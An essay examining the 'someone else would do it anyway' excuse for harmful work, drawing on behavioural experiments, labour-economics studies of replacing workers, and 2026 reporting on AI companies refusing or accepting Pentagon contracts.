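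In another version, the eight members chose one after another, and each could see what the earlier ones had done. People who went first behaved much like people deciding alone, with 43.3% taking the money. But once somebody had destroyed the donation, all but 8 of the 153 people who chose afterwards took the money. By the second round, 76.7% of those going first took it. Most of those who had turned it down in the first round had seen someone later in the order destroy the donation anyway.

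The model also suggests where behaviour would settle if people repeated the choice until their guesses about each other were correct. In groups of eight, practically everyone except those who refuse on principle would take the money. In groups of three, behaviour could settle with either about 14% or about 86% taking it. The same people, with the same feelings about mice, could reach either outcome, depending on what they expected of each other at first. This is the assurance game between Ruth and Nadia again, and it suggests that the number of people qualified for a job affects both the chance that one refusal matters and whether anybody thinks refusing is worth trying.

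Unlike candidates for a job, people in the groups of eight don't take each other's place, because each person who says yes gets €10 whatever the others do. As an example from a real job, Falk and colleagues cite Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses. Fastow later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

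### Traders who can replace one another

Ziegler and colleagues built a market that is the closest laboratory equivalent to replacement in a job. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, one unit at a time, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine that the researchers would otherwise have made to UNICEF. The gain for a buyer and seller to share fell from up to €3.80 in the earliest trades to €0.20 in the last, while the loss to UNICEF stayed the same.

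The researchers ran three versions with 100 people in each. In SINGLE each person could trade one unit, and in MULTI each could trade three. If someone in either market held back, nobody else could use their allowance, so total trade had to fall short of the maximum. FULL had the same prices and maximum as MULTI but no personal limits. Any trader could make all fifteen trades, so if one person held back, another could trade instead.

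| Market | Units each person could trade | Trades made, as a share of the maximum | People who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
| MULTI | 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| FULL | 15 | 99.0% | 83% |

In the FULL condition, people behaved as though the vaccine did not matter to them. But when the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for €0.20. One participant wrote afterwards that their faith in humanity had "taken a giant blow".

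Trade could have reached 99% without anybody using the replacement excuse. Two or three traders who cared nothing about measles could have made all the late trades while the others objected and stayed out. The researchers call this market selection, and a company also relies on it when it fills its posts from a willing minority.

Selection explained very little in this market. Before trading, everyone stated how much money they would need to cancel a donation. In FULL, 94% of the people who cared less than the median tried to make the least profitable trades, as did 72% of those who cared more. The researchers also formed new groups only from people with middling concern and told them so. These groups had no especially callous traders but still made 99.8% of the possible trades, compared with 100% in groups made up of the most and least concerned people.

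To test the excuse directly, the researchers changed what traders believed about the others. Just before the thirteenth unit, they showed some groups the results of an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 of the ten traders had tried to trade that unit. They showed other groups a session in which nobody had. The instructions warned that the earlier session might have had different trading limits. Traders who saw the inactive session expected about 3.6 of the nine others to try to trade the unit, compared with 7.3 among those who saw the busy session. Among traders whose turn it was to make the first offers, 44% of those who saw the inactive session tried to trade, compared with 70% of those who saw the busy one.

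This is the best evidence in any of these studies that expecting others to act makes people act, because the researchers controlled who expected what. It is slightly weaker evidence for the replacement excuse, because people may instead be copying others or resent being the only ones to go without. In a related pair of treatments, the researchers had also asked traders to estimate the chance that their own behaviour would decide whether the next unit sold. These estimates were unrelated to how many other traders they expected to be active, and didn't predict trading in the way the excuse implies. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the questions were too demanding for people who were also trading, which is plausible because outsiders who answered both questions without having to trade were more consistent.

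Traders in FULL expected many others to trade, and they were close to correct, partly because some people traded on that expectation. Trading also seems to have affected participants' later judgments and choices. After the two markets with several units each, they underestimated how much the others cared about the donation. The price at which they themselves would cancel a €1.50 donation had also fallen by about 20 cents, even though they were now deciding alone and had nobody else to blame.

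### A seat on the flight to Paris

In the laboratory markets, other people really could step in. Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the effect of merely mentioning that possibility in a preliminary paper, *Excuse My Behavior*. They surveyed 2,369 adults who were broadly representative of the German population and asked each to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a less polluting but more expensive train for €110. The trip was imaginary, but for one participant in five, the researchers carried out the consequences of one choice. They paid the participant €25 if the choice was the flight, or funded a 156 kg cut in carbon dioxide emissions if it was the train.

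People who read that the flight would leave anyway and that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead" chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who read nothing extra, after adjustment for differences between the groups. For people who read an excuse about waste, that "a seat might remain empty" if they didn't fly, the difference was 12.1 points.

Another group read only the background facts: both journeys would definitely take place, seats were still available, and other people faced the same decision. These facts alone raised the choice of the flight by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. That leaves only about 2 points for the replacement sentence, which could easily be chance, compared with nearly 9 for the empty seat. The replacement sentence had a similar effect on the choice of a cheap T-shirt over an organic one, and almost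 none on whether people bought apples from New Zealand or Germany. Overall, the waste excuse seems to have worked, and the replacement excuse may have worked a little.

The two excuses contradict each other, since one depends on somebody else taking the seat and the other on the seat staying empty. But both suggest that the plane will pollute whether or not the person flies, and people may find that more persuasive than the idea that another passenger would take their place. If so, it could be easier to win over an engineer by telling her that the company has already bought the chips and trained the model than by telling her about the other applicants.

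*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, contains a later version of this work. A follow-up found that the effects of the excuses can last, and that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others do doesn't reliably undo them. The dissertation also includes a new experiment in which one shopper could buy up to two polluting products and a second shopper could then buy whatever was left. Total purchases were higher than in a market with only one shopper. The increase came mainly from second shoppers buying what the first had left, and Holzmann found little sign that first shoppers were exploiting the excuse.

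So people can decline to use replacement as an excuse even when it is real. One possible reason is that buying both products meant leaving none for the other person, and participants thought it less acceptable to take everything in a shared market. The traders in FULL faced no such clear rule of fairness, and each had four possible replacements rather than one.

### When a norm holds people back

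If most engineers think a kind of work is wrong, that shared view might stop them from using the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir tested the effect of moral norms on the excuse in a series of experiments. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), they concluded that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm of moral conduct limits the excuse's effect. They made a stronger claim in their 2017 working paper of the same title, writing that people do not use the excuse if a norm classes the selfish act as immoral, but tend to use it if there is no such norm.

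The results from FULL seem to contradict this. On average, participants there rated cancelling a donation for €1 as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", and participants in SINGLE and MULTI gave much the same rating. The norm was about equally strong in all three markets, but hardly anybody in FULL followed it.

Part of the answer may be that this norm was rather mild. When Bartling and colleagues asked a separate group of 62 people about taking 20 francs at the expense of a leprosy patient, 61 expected most others to disapprove, and the most common answer was the harshest one available. Given an excuse, people might well cancel a vaccine donation even if they think doing so is slightly improper, and still refuse to do something they think disgraceful. The question in the FULL experiment was also about accepting an offer worth €1, without specifying whether someone else would otherwise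 have accepted it, which was the fact that mattered most to the traders. A trader could sincerely call the sale improper in general and still think her own sale harmless because it was going to happen anyway.

It probably matters more that traders in FULL could watch the norm collapse. Over four rounds they saw unit after unit sell, and those who expected more of the others to trade were more willing to trade themselves. Many people follow a norm only as long as they think others are following it. On that view, a norm can stop people from being the first to use the excuse but becomes much weaker once they have seen others use it. The charity groups that chose in sequence fit this well. In the first round, those who went first were about as generous as people deciding alone, but not in the second.

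An excuse might also change the norm itself, but the German survey gives only patchy support for that. People who read the replacement sentence thought more of their fellow participants would choose the flight, but they did not find flying more acceptable than people who had read only the background facts. For the T-shirts and apples, the replacement sentence seemed to make the more polluting choice slightly more acceptable. The survey asked about acceptability after people had chosen, so some may just have been defending their choice.

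I would put most weight on what people see others do, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question. It would compare strong and weak norms in the same market and vary what traders learn about one another. Until then, it would be rash to assume that widespread disapproval of a weapons contract will keep engineers from working on it.

Onlookers may be part of the problem, because they seem to accept something like the excuse when they judge others. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people how responsible a village's carpenter, blacksmith and tailor each were for a ship they had built together. In three experiments, people gave less responsibility to those who would have been easier to replace. The paper's model bases responsibility on the chance that no replacement would have been available. If each spare worker has a 50% chance of being free,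 that chance is 1 in 8 for a carpenter with three possible replacements and 1 in 2 for a tailor with one, so the tailor gets more of the credit. But the ship always got built in these experiments, and people may be less forgiving when the villagers build something that kills, as Fastow's remark suggests.

### From ten euros to a career

The most useful finding for AI workers is probably that the excuse reinforces itself. An engineer who expects others to accept a job is more likely to accept it, and by accepting it she gives the next candidate a reason to expect the same. This can happen even if nobody is especially greedy or callous. In the FULL market, a group of people with ordinary consciences did as much damage as a group that included the least scrupulous.

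News of refusals could slow this down. Traders who saw a session in which nobody had traded became noticeably less willing to trade, whereas shared disapproval did little to restrain the traders in FULL. If the same is true of engineers, learning that eight people have turned down a post may affect a candidate more than reading that eight hundred object to the contract. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" told their colleagues what they thought without saying what they would do. But the German follow-up found that correcting beliefs about other people's behaviour was not a reliable remedy, and accurate information can also make people less likely to refuse. Participants in the groups of eight overestimated their influence, and some refused the money only because of that mistake. Similarly, an engineer who learns how many people have applied for the job she is considering might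 no longer see a reason to turn it down.

Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations give individuals clear responsibility instead of spreading it over a group, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest limits that make each trader pivotal again. An AI company could similarly let a named engineer block a release, with no colleague able to approve it in her place, though a company keen to release the model has little reason to adopt such a rule.

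None of these experiments shows whether the excuse is a good one. In the groups of eight, nearly everyone who took the money could truthfully say that taking it made no difference, yet the children's charity still lost €120 each time. A strict consequentialist will say that each of the eight did nothing wrong, while Parfit would say that they did harm together. The percentages can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how often people act on premise 3, which isn't evidence that the premise is true.

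The experiments also leave out the strong version of the argument, that your replacement would do more harm than you. Every trader in FULL did the same damage per trade, and the harm to a mouse was the same whoever took the €10. Nobody could take the money to keep out someone worse, or do the harmful thing more carefully than the next person would have. Safety researchers who join a frontier AI company usually give reasons of that kind. None of these experiments tests whether they are right, or whether "my replacement would be worse" tempts people more easily than "my replacement would be the same".

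The experiments also didn't involve job offers. Most of the laboratory participants were students who chose anonymously, were paid about the price of lunch, and went home after an hour or two. Ruth would have a salary to lose, colleagues who knew what she worked on, and years to learn what the system did to people. She might behave better than the students because her name would be on the work and she would have to explain it to her family. But she might behave worse, since people in groups became more selfish after only one repetition, and she would repeat her choice every working day.

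Real workers also choose where to apply, whereas the researchers put people into markets whether or not they wanted to trade. That assignment helps explain why so many conscientious people were there to use the excuse. An engineer who objects to targeting software can ignore the recruiter's email and keep working for a hospital. Selection may therefore matter much more in hiring than it did in FULL, and an experiment on pay for immoral work, described in the next section, found that people do sort themselves this way. The engineers most open to the replacement excuse may be those who joined to work on something harmless and then learned that their employer had signed a military contract.

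## Evidence on how easily workers are replaced

Ruth believes that if she turns the job down, someone equally good will soon be doing it. Resignations are a poor test of that belief because people often leave firms that are already in trouble, which may not want to replace them. Economists have instead studied losses of workers that were unrelated to how the work was going, especially sudden deaths.

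### Deaths in small German firms

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used social security records to follow about 34,000 German firms, with roughly 30 staff at most, after an employee died unexpectedly. They excluded deaths of workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, because the firm might have expected them. They compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year.

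On average, the firms made 0.40 extra hires in the first year after a worker's death, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They were short by 0.34 workers in the first year and 0.12 in the second, and after that the shortfall was too small to detect. Extra hires totaled less than one per death because some of the people who died would have left soon anyway, and their colleagues became slightly more likely to stay.

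These figures allow a rough estimate of the replacement rate for a single firm. Had the workers lived and left at a steady pace, they would have spent an average of about 3.6 of the next five years at the firm. The firms ended up short by about half a worker-year in total, so they replaced nearly nine-tenths of the labour they lost. This is good evidence for premise 1 at the level of a single employer. The industry's replacement rate could still be much lower, since some of the new staff may have come from rivals that didn't refill their posts.

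It is harder to tell whether the new staff were as good, but the firms acted as though outsiders were a poor substitute. Coworkers' pay rose by an average of €187, or about 0.7%, in the first year after a death, and by €224 for those in the same line of work as the person who died. If a firm could hire someone just as useful, the death would give it no reason to pay coworkers more. The firms also hired older and more experienced people than they would otherwise have chosen.

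From these reactions, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, or $130,000 to $556,000 for an engineer earning $200,000. The lowest figure assumes some of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of what firms spend on hiring and training usually give about one month's pay, but they leave out the cost of losing someone who knew the job and of persuading everyone else to stay.

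The workers who died had been at their firms for over nine years on average, so this is the effect of losing an established colleague. If Ruth turns down the recruiter, the company loses only the time it spent on her interviews.

Specialists are harder to replace, especially where few people nearby do the same work. An earlier version of the study, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining 2022), looked at occupations in which experience raises pay the most. When someone in one of these occupations died, coworkers in the same line of work gained €440 in places with few such workers and €111 in places with many. Firms also hired fewer replacements where such workers were scarce, 0.36 per death compared with 0.48 where they were plentiful. In the most specialised occupations, coworkers in *other* lines of work lost about €364, probably because they were less useful without the specialist.

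High local unemployment, however, didn't seem to make replacement easier. If anything, the survivors' pay rose more where unemployment was high. Jäger and Heining suggest that a larger pool may contain more unsuitable applicants, which makes a good match harder to find. This is another reason for Ruth not to treat the recruiter's forty applications as strong evidence that the job is easy to fill.

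The typical worker in these studies was a man of 47 with an apprenticeship, and half the firms were manufacturers. A frontier AI company, by contrast, can move an engineer from another team while it looks for a new one, and it usually recruits in cities where many people have the right training. Both differences suggest a shorter gap than the German one for an ordinary engineer. They help much less in replacing the only person who understands part of a system.

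### Losing the best scientists

Between 1933 and 1940 the Nazi government dismissed about 15% of the physicists at German and Austrian universities, 14% of the chemists and 19% of the mathematicians. Most were Jewish, and eleven had won or would win Nobel Prizes. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) traced what happened to their departments up to 1980. Some departments lost far more of their staff than others, which made comparison possible. Heidelberg, for example, lost 60% of its mathematicians and none of its physicists.

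A department that lost 10% of its scientists published about 0.21 standard deviations less in the short run (a standard deviation is a measure of how much departments normally differ), and the damage was still visible in 1980. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist.

The departments hired replacements, but weaker ones, and Waldinger thinks this is a key reason the damage lasted. He estimates that the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third. The dismissed scientists wrote only 1,181 such papers, so most of the loss was in work that better hires might have done later. An employer can fill a star's post quickly and still suffer for decades, because good people want to work with other good people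 and know how to recognise them.

One resignation from an AI company would have a far smaller effect than these dismissals did. Some departments lost more than half their staff at once, and the regime gave many talented people reason to stay away. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, so science as a whole lost much less than Germany did. Similarly, a researcher who leaves one frontier AI company for another takes most of her output with her, so if she thinks the whole industry is doing harm, she has prevented very little of it.

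A death removes a scientist from the whole field. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each, so the total loss per death was about the normal output of two to four coauthors, on top of the star's own work. The decline was largest among coauthors who worked on topics closely related to the star's. Coauthors of stars with good connections to funding agencies did no worse than the rest, so losing the star's ideas seems to have hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence.

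A later paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examines whole research topics after the deaths of 452 star scientists, some sudden and some expected. The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%, but the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and within five years the newcomers had fully made up the loss. Many of them came from other fields. The number of their papers that reached the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star.

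This suggests that a leading researcher may not slow a harmful field by leaving it. Her own group may struggle for years while the field carries on at the same pace, perhaps with better ideas. But her leaving can change the field's direction, since the newcomers drew on different earlier work. That may matter a great deal if some ways of building AI are safer than others.

However, the biologists' topics recovered because outsiders could enter them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to sciences such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that everyone works in a few large teams. Frontier AI is similar, because a newcomer with a better idea still needs an enormous number of chips to test it at full scale. A leading researcher's departure may therefore leave a more lasting gap than it would in biology.

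### Who takes the job instead

The strong version of the replaceability argument depends on what kind of person steps in. Adam Smith thought that opera singers earned "exorbitant rewards" because the public thought their profession disreputable, which kept other people out of it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, apply the same idea to jobs such as selling tobacco or making weapons. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

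w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people think the job is, θ is how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of her best alternative. If m goes up, fewer people accept the job at the old wage, so pay has to rise, and the job goes to people with a low θ.

They tested this first by asking people to rate how immoral different industries were. In Swiss labour market data, the industries rated more immoral paid more, even after allowing for many differences between workers and between jobs. Because these industries might still differ in ways the data don't record, the researchers also set up laboratory labour markets in which participants named the lowest wage they would accept. The immoral job required them to make a dishonest statement and reduce a donation to a good cause. The neutral job was almost identical but harmed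 nobody. The immoral job paid substantially more, even as participants gained experience. People who had shown less concern about acting immorally in a separate test got more of the immoral jobs, but not more of the neutral ones.

If Ruth refuses a job on moral grounds, her replacement will probably mind it less than she does. That supports the strong version, but less than one might expect. Suppose a company needs three engineers for a targeting project. Four equally skilled candidates could each earn $200,000 elsewhere, and they would want an extra $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000 respectively to work on targeting. The company has to pay $220,000 to get three of them, and it gets the three who mind least. Ruth would normally want an extra $80,000, so she doesn't take the job.

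Now suppose Ruth accepts the strong version and takes one of the posts, at whatever the company is paying, to keep out someone worse. The company then needs only two of the others, and it can get them for $210,000. She keeps out the engineer who wanted an extra $20,000, the most reluctant of the three. The engineer who needed no persuading is still on the team, and Ruth has cut the company's wage bill by $30,000. This result depends on pay adjusting until just enough people accept. If the company instead sets its pay high and chooses from a queue of applicants, she might keep out any of them, including the zealot.

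People who mind doing a harmful job also won't necessarily behave well in it. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, the number of immoral jobs was fixed, so refusing one couldn't reduce how many people did the work. But anyone who got the job could reduce the harm it did, at some cost to themselves. This is close to an ideal case for the strong version. A participant who cared only about the harm should have wanted this job as much as a comparable one that did good. Instead, participants with stronger moral concerns tended to avoid it. They seem to have wanted to stay uninvolved, as George did when he turned down the weapons laboratory.

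The people who took the immoral jobs behaved better than expected. They reduced the harm more often than people hired for the good job increased the benefit. Schneider and colleagues have some evidence that the higher pay made them more generous, and also suggest that some may have been making up for having taken the job. The study compares two jobs, not two kinds of people in the same job, so a more scrupulous group might have reduced the harm even further. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone willing to take Ruth's post would be reckless in it. Ziegler and colleagues likewise found that most of the people who stepped in had ordinary consciences in the market where any trader could replace any other.

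Refusals also cost the employer money. If one of the three engineers in the example quits on principle, the company must pay everyone $240,000 to bring in the fourth, and its wage bill rises from $660,000 to $720,000. A project worth $700,000 a year would become unprofitable with a team of three, but one worth $50 million would go ahead, and the main effect would be a $20,000 raise for the two engineers who minded the work least. Some companies take such costs seriously. Schneider and colleagues note that tobacco firms have told shareholders and regulators that their image makes recruitment difficult, and that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data.

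### Pay and departures at AI companies

Frontier AI companies don't think their best researchers are easy to replace. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, made offers in 2025 that rivalled the pay of professional athletes. According to Entrepreneur, Ruoming Pang left Apple for a reported package of $200 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put Meta's largest packages at $300 million over four years. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a Meta spokesman called such figures false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's pay, but OpenAI raised its own pay in response to Meta's offers. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, gave a more typical range of $3 million to $7 million a year for senior research scientists. It also reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as if someone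 had "broken into our home and stolen something" after several colleagues left for Meta.

These offers went to a small number of people, so they don't show that an ordinary engineer like Ruth is irreplaceable. Even for those people, the offers don't show how much work a refusal would prevent. Pang's move from Apple to Meta left the industry with the same number of researchers.

We can't infer the replacement rate from pay, because it depends on whether supply or demand responds more to price. For leading researchers, neither responds much, since they take years to train and some companies will spend enormous sums on them. Losing even one person therefore pushes pay up a lot, whichever of the two responds more.

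The effect of senior departures on particular projects is no easier to determine. Nusca (2026), in *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*, reported that in August 2026 Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original June target. Google had recently lost Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Their departures may have delayed the model, but trouble with the model may also have encouraged people to leave, and Nusca doesn't claim that either caused the other. Technical problems or a chip shortage could also have caused the delay.

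The researchers who left stayed in AI. Shazeer and Jumper went to direct competitors. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found Discovery Loop with three other former Google researchers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in it and agreed to supply its computing power. But Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news that Demis Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind, which suggests investors thought that the people at the top mattered, or at least that the upheaval did.

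### When the replacement is an AI system

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Ruth's replacement may not be a person. The German firms took a year or two to make up for a lost worker because they had to find and train somebody, but a company can start another copy of a coding agent (an AI system that does programming tasks by itself) in minutes, and the copy is as good as the original. If the remaining engineers can supervise a few more agents, the company may get the same work done without refilling the post.

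Automation can also raise the number of refusals needed to leave a post empty. If there are 12 qualified candidates for 10 posts, 3 refusals are enough. If agents do so much of the work that the company needs only 3 engineers, 10 of the same 12 people have to refuse. Ruth's refusal is then much less likely to decide whether a post stays empty.

If she is pivotal, though, her refusal matters more, because each of the three posts accounts for a third of the human work. Suppose agents write 90% of the code on a project and ten engineers write the rest. If one engineer leaves, the project loses 1% of its code. But if each engineer also directs a tenth of the agents, and nobody can take on any more, the project loses 10%, as it would have before it used agents. How much an engineer's refusal matters therefore depends less on how much code she writes than on how many agents one person can competently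 direct.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the people who direct the work are harder to replace than the systems they use. Waldinger compared the dismissal of scientists with the Allied bombing of their laboratories. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, and may have gained from new facilities, while those that had lost people were still behind in 1980. Coding agents are like laboratories in that a company with enough money can get more of them. The comparison is imperfect because agents, unlike laboratories, increasingly do part of the thinking. The German coworkers who lost pay when a specialist died are better evidence on this point, since they were skilled people whose work was worth less without the specialist's.

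The few people who oversee AI systems also decide what those systems will refuse to do. A human replacement for Ruth might read about a strike on a wedding, develop doubts, and resign or warn a colleague. An AI agent does what its training and permissions allow, and thousands of copies share the same training. When Anthropic refused to let the War Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons, it set a limit on every copy. Someone who sets such limits, or refuses to remove them, can affect far more work than an engineer who declines to write one part of one system. The strong version of the argument is also most plausible here, because a careless replacement in that position would do more damage.

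That influence may not last. Discovery Loop says it aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, which includes much of what senior researchers now do. If it or a rival succeeds, companies will need fewer people to direct the work, too. Those who direct it now and would refuse to go beyond a certain point have more power to enforce that limit while the company still depends on them.

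## What happened when AI firms refused military work

Even a limit that covers every copy of a model will prevent little harm if the customer can get the same work from another company. Two companies have refused work for the Pentagon. Google decided in 2018 to leave a project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. Each refusal is a test of whether refused work moves to another worker or firm, which is called displacement.

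### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The software was meant to pick out objects such as vehicles and buildings, which is much like the work Ruth has been offered. Google supplied some of the machine learning. When news of the project spread inside the company in early 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

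Maven continued with other contractors. The best known is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System militaries now use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Air Force Times (2026) put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, far more than Google's part of the project had been worth.

It is much harder to say whether Google's departure slowed Maven down. Google kept working until its contract ended, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers. Maven also grew from a tool for sorting video into a targeting platform, so there is no fixed product to compare with the original schedule. The project survived, but it may have lost some months or used weaker software for a while, since few companies in 2018 knew as much about machine learning as Google did.

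Google's own refusal ended in 2025, when it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the news site sued to obtain. In July 2025, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build military prototypes, for purposes from logistics to "warfighting".

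Google still turned down some work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey voice commands, Tom's Hardware reported. But xAI and a team including OpenAI were competing for the same $100 million prize, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), so the Pentagon had other entrants.

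On 28 April, Reuters relayed a report that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The day before, more than 560 employees had published a letter urging their chief executive to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). OpenAI and xAI already had classified deals, so a second refusal would have lost Google a customer without keeping AI off those networks. This is the weak version of the replaceability argument, applied to a company.

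### Anthropic's two limits

By 2025 the project Google had left was running partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude was the first model the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, where the military used it through Palantir's software. Anthropic didn't object to most military work, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract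 for AI services.

The main difficulty was the word "lawful". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow the surveillance he feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved, mostly because he considered current AI too unreliable. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

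On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. The customer was now using the replaceability argument to put pressure on the supplier. Other officials were less confident. One had conceded to Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses. Another said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that disentangling Claude would be painful and that Anthropic would "pay a price" for that.

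Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the limits on Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. The risk designation comes from a law Congress passed to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Amodei noted that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

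Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement that evening.

### Who replaced Claude, and when

OpenAI signed within hours, but talks were already under way. A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported that three other leading companies were negotiating with the Pentagon. xAI reached a deal for classified work before Anthropic's talks broke down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the OpenAI deal "was definitely rushed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). After the signing, it took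 about another six months to move most of the classified work.

The military kept using Claude for much of that time. Trump had allowed six months for the phase-out, and a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, or until about 1 September. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to provide the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran after the ban, including to identify targets.

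Anthropic's refusal did little to delay military operations, and the company had not intended it to. It also could not easily have caused a sudden gap in service because, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in court, it cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Google had also worked until its contract expired. A worker who serves out her notice and trains her successor similarly removes much of the delay that might have been the main effect of her leaving.

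Smaller companies moved quickly to take on military work. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a contract with the Space Force and signed it within weeks of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic becoming public (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). Its chief executive had "a sneaky suspicion" that the dispute had helped but admitted he couldn't prove it.

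The eight companies the Pentagon named on 1 May were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had well-known models that could plausibly do what Claude had been doing. Several of the others chiefly provide chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) adds that some of the contracts were unfinished and that the announcement didn't say when the models would arrive.

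DefenseScoop reported that at the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had first spent months in security testing.

The best figure for classified work comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. On 10 September he said that about 90% of it had moved to other companies' models, that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was speaking 195 days after Trump's order, and the Pentagon had narrowly missed its own 180-day target. In March the head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, had said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

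Michael had an incentive to make the change sound easy, and he didn't say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% might include the hardest cases. Still, if he was roughly right, the replacement rate for Anthropic's existing classified work was at least 0.9 after about half a year, and the military could still use Claude for most of that time.

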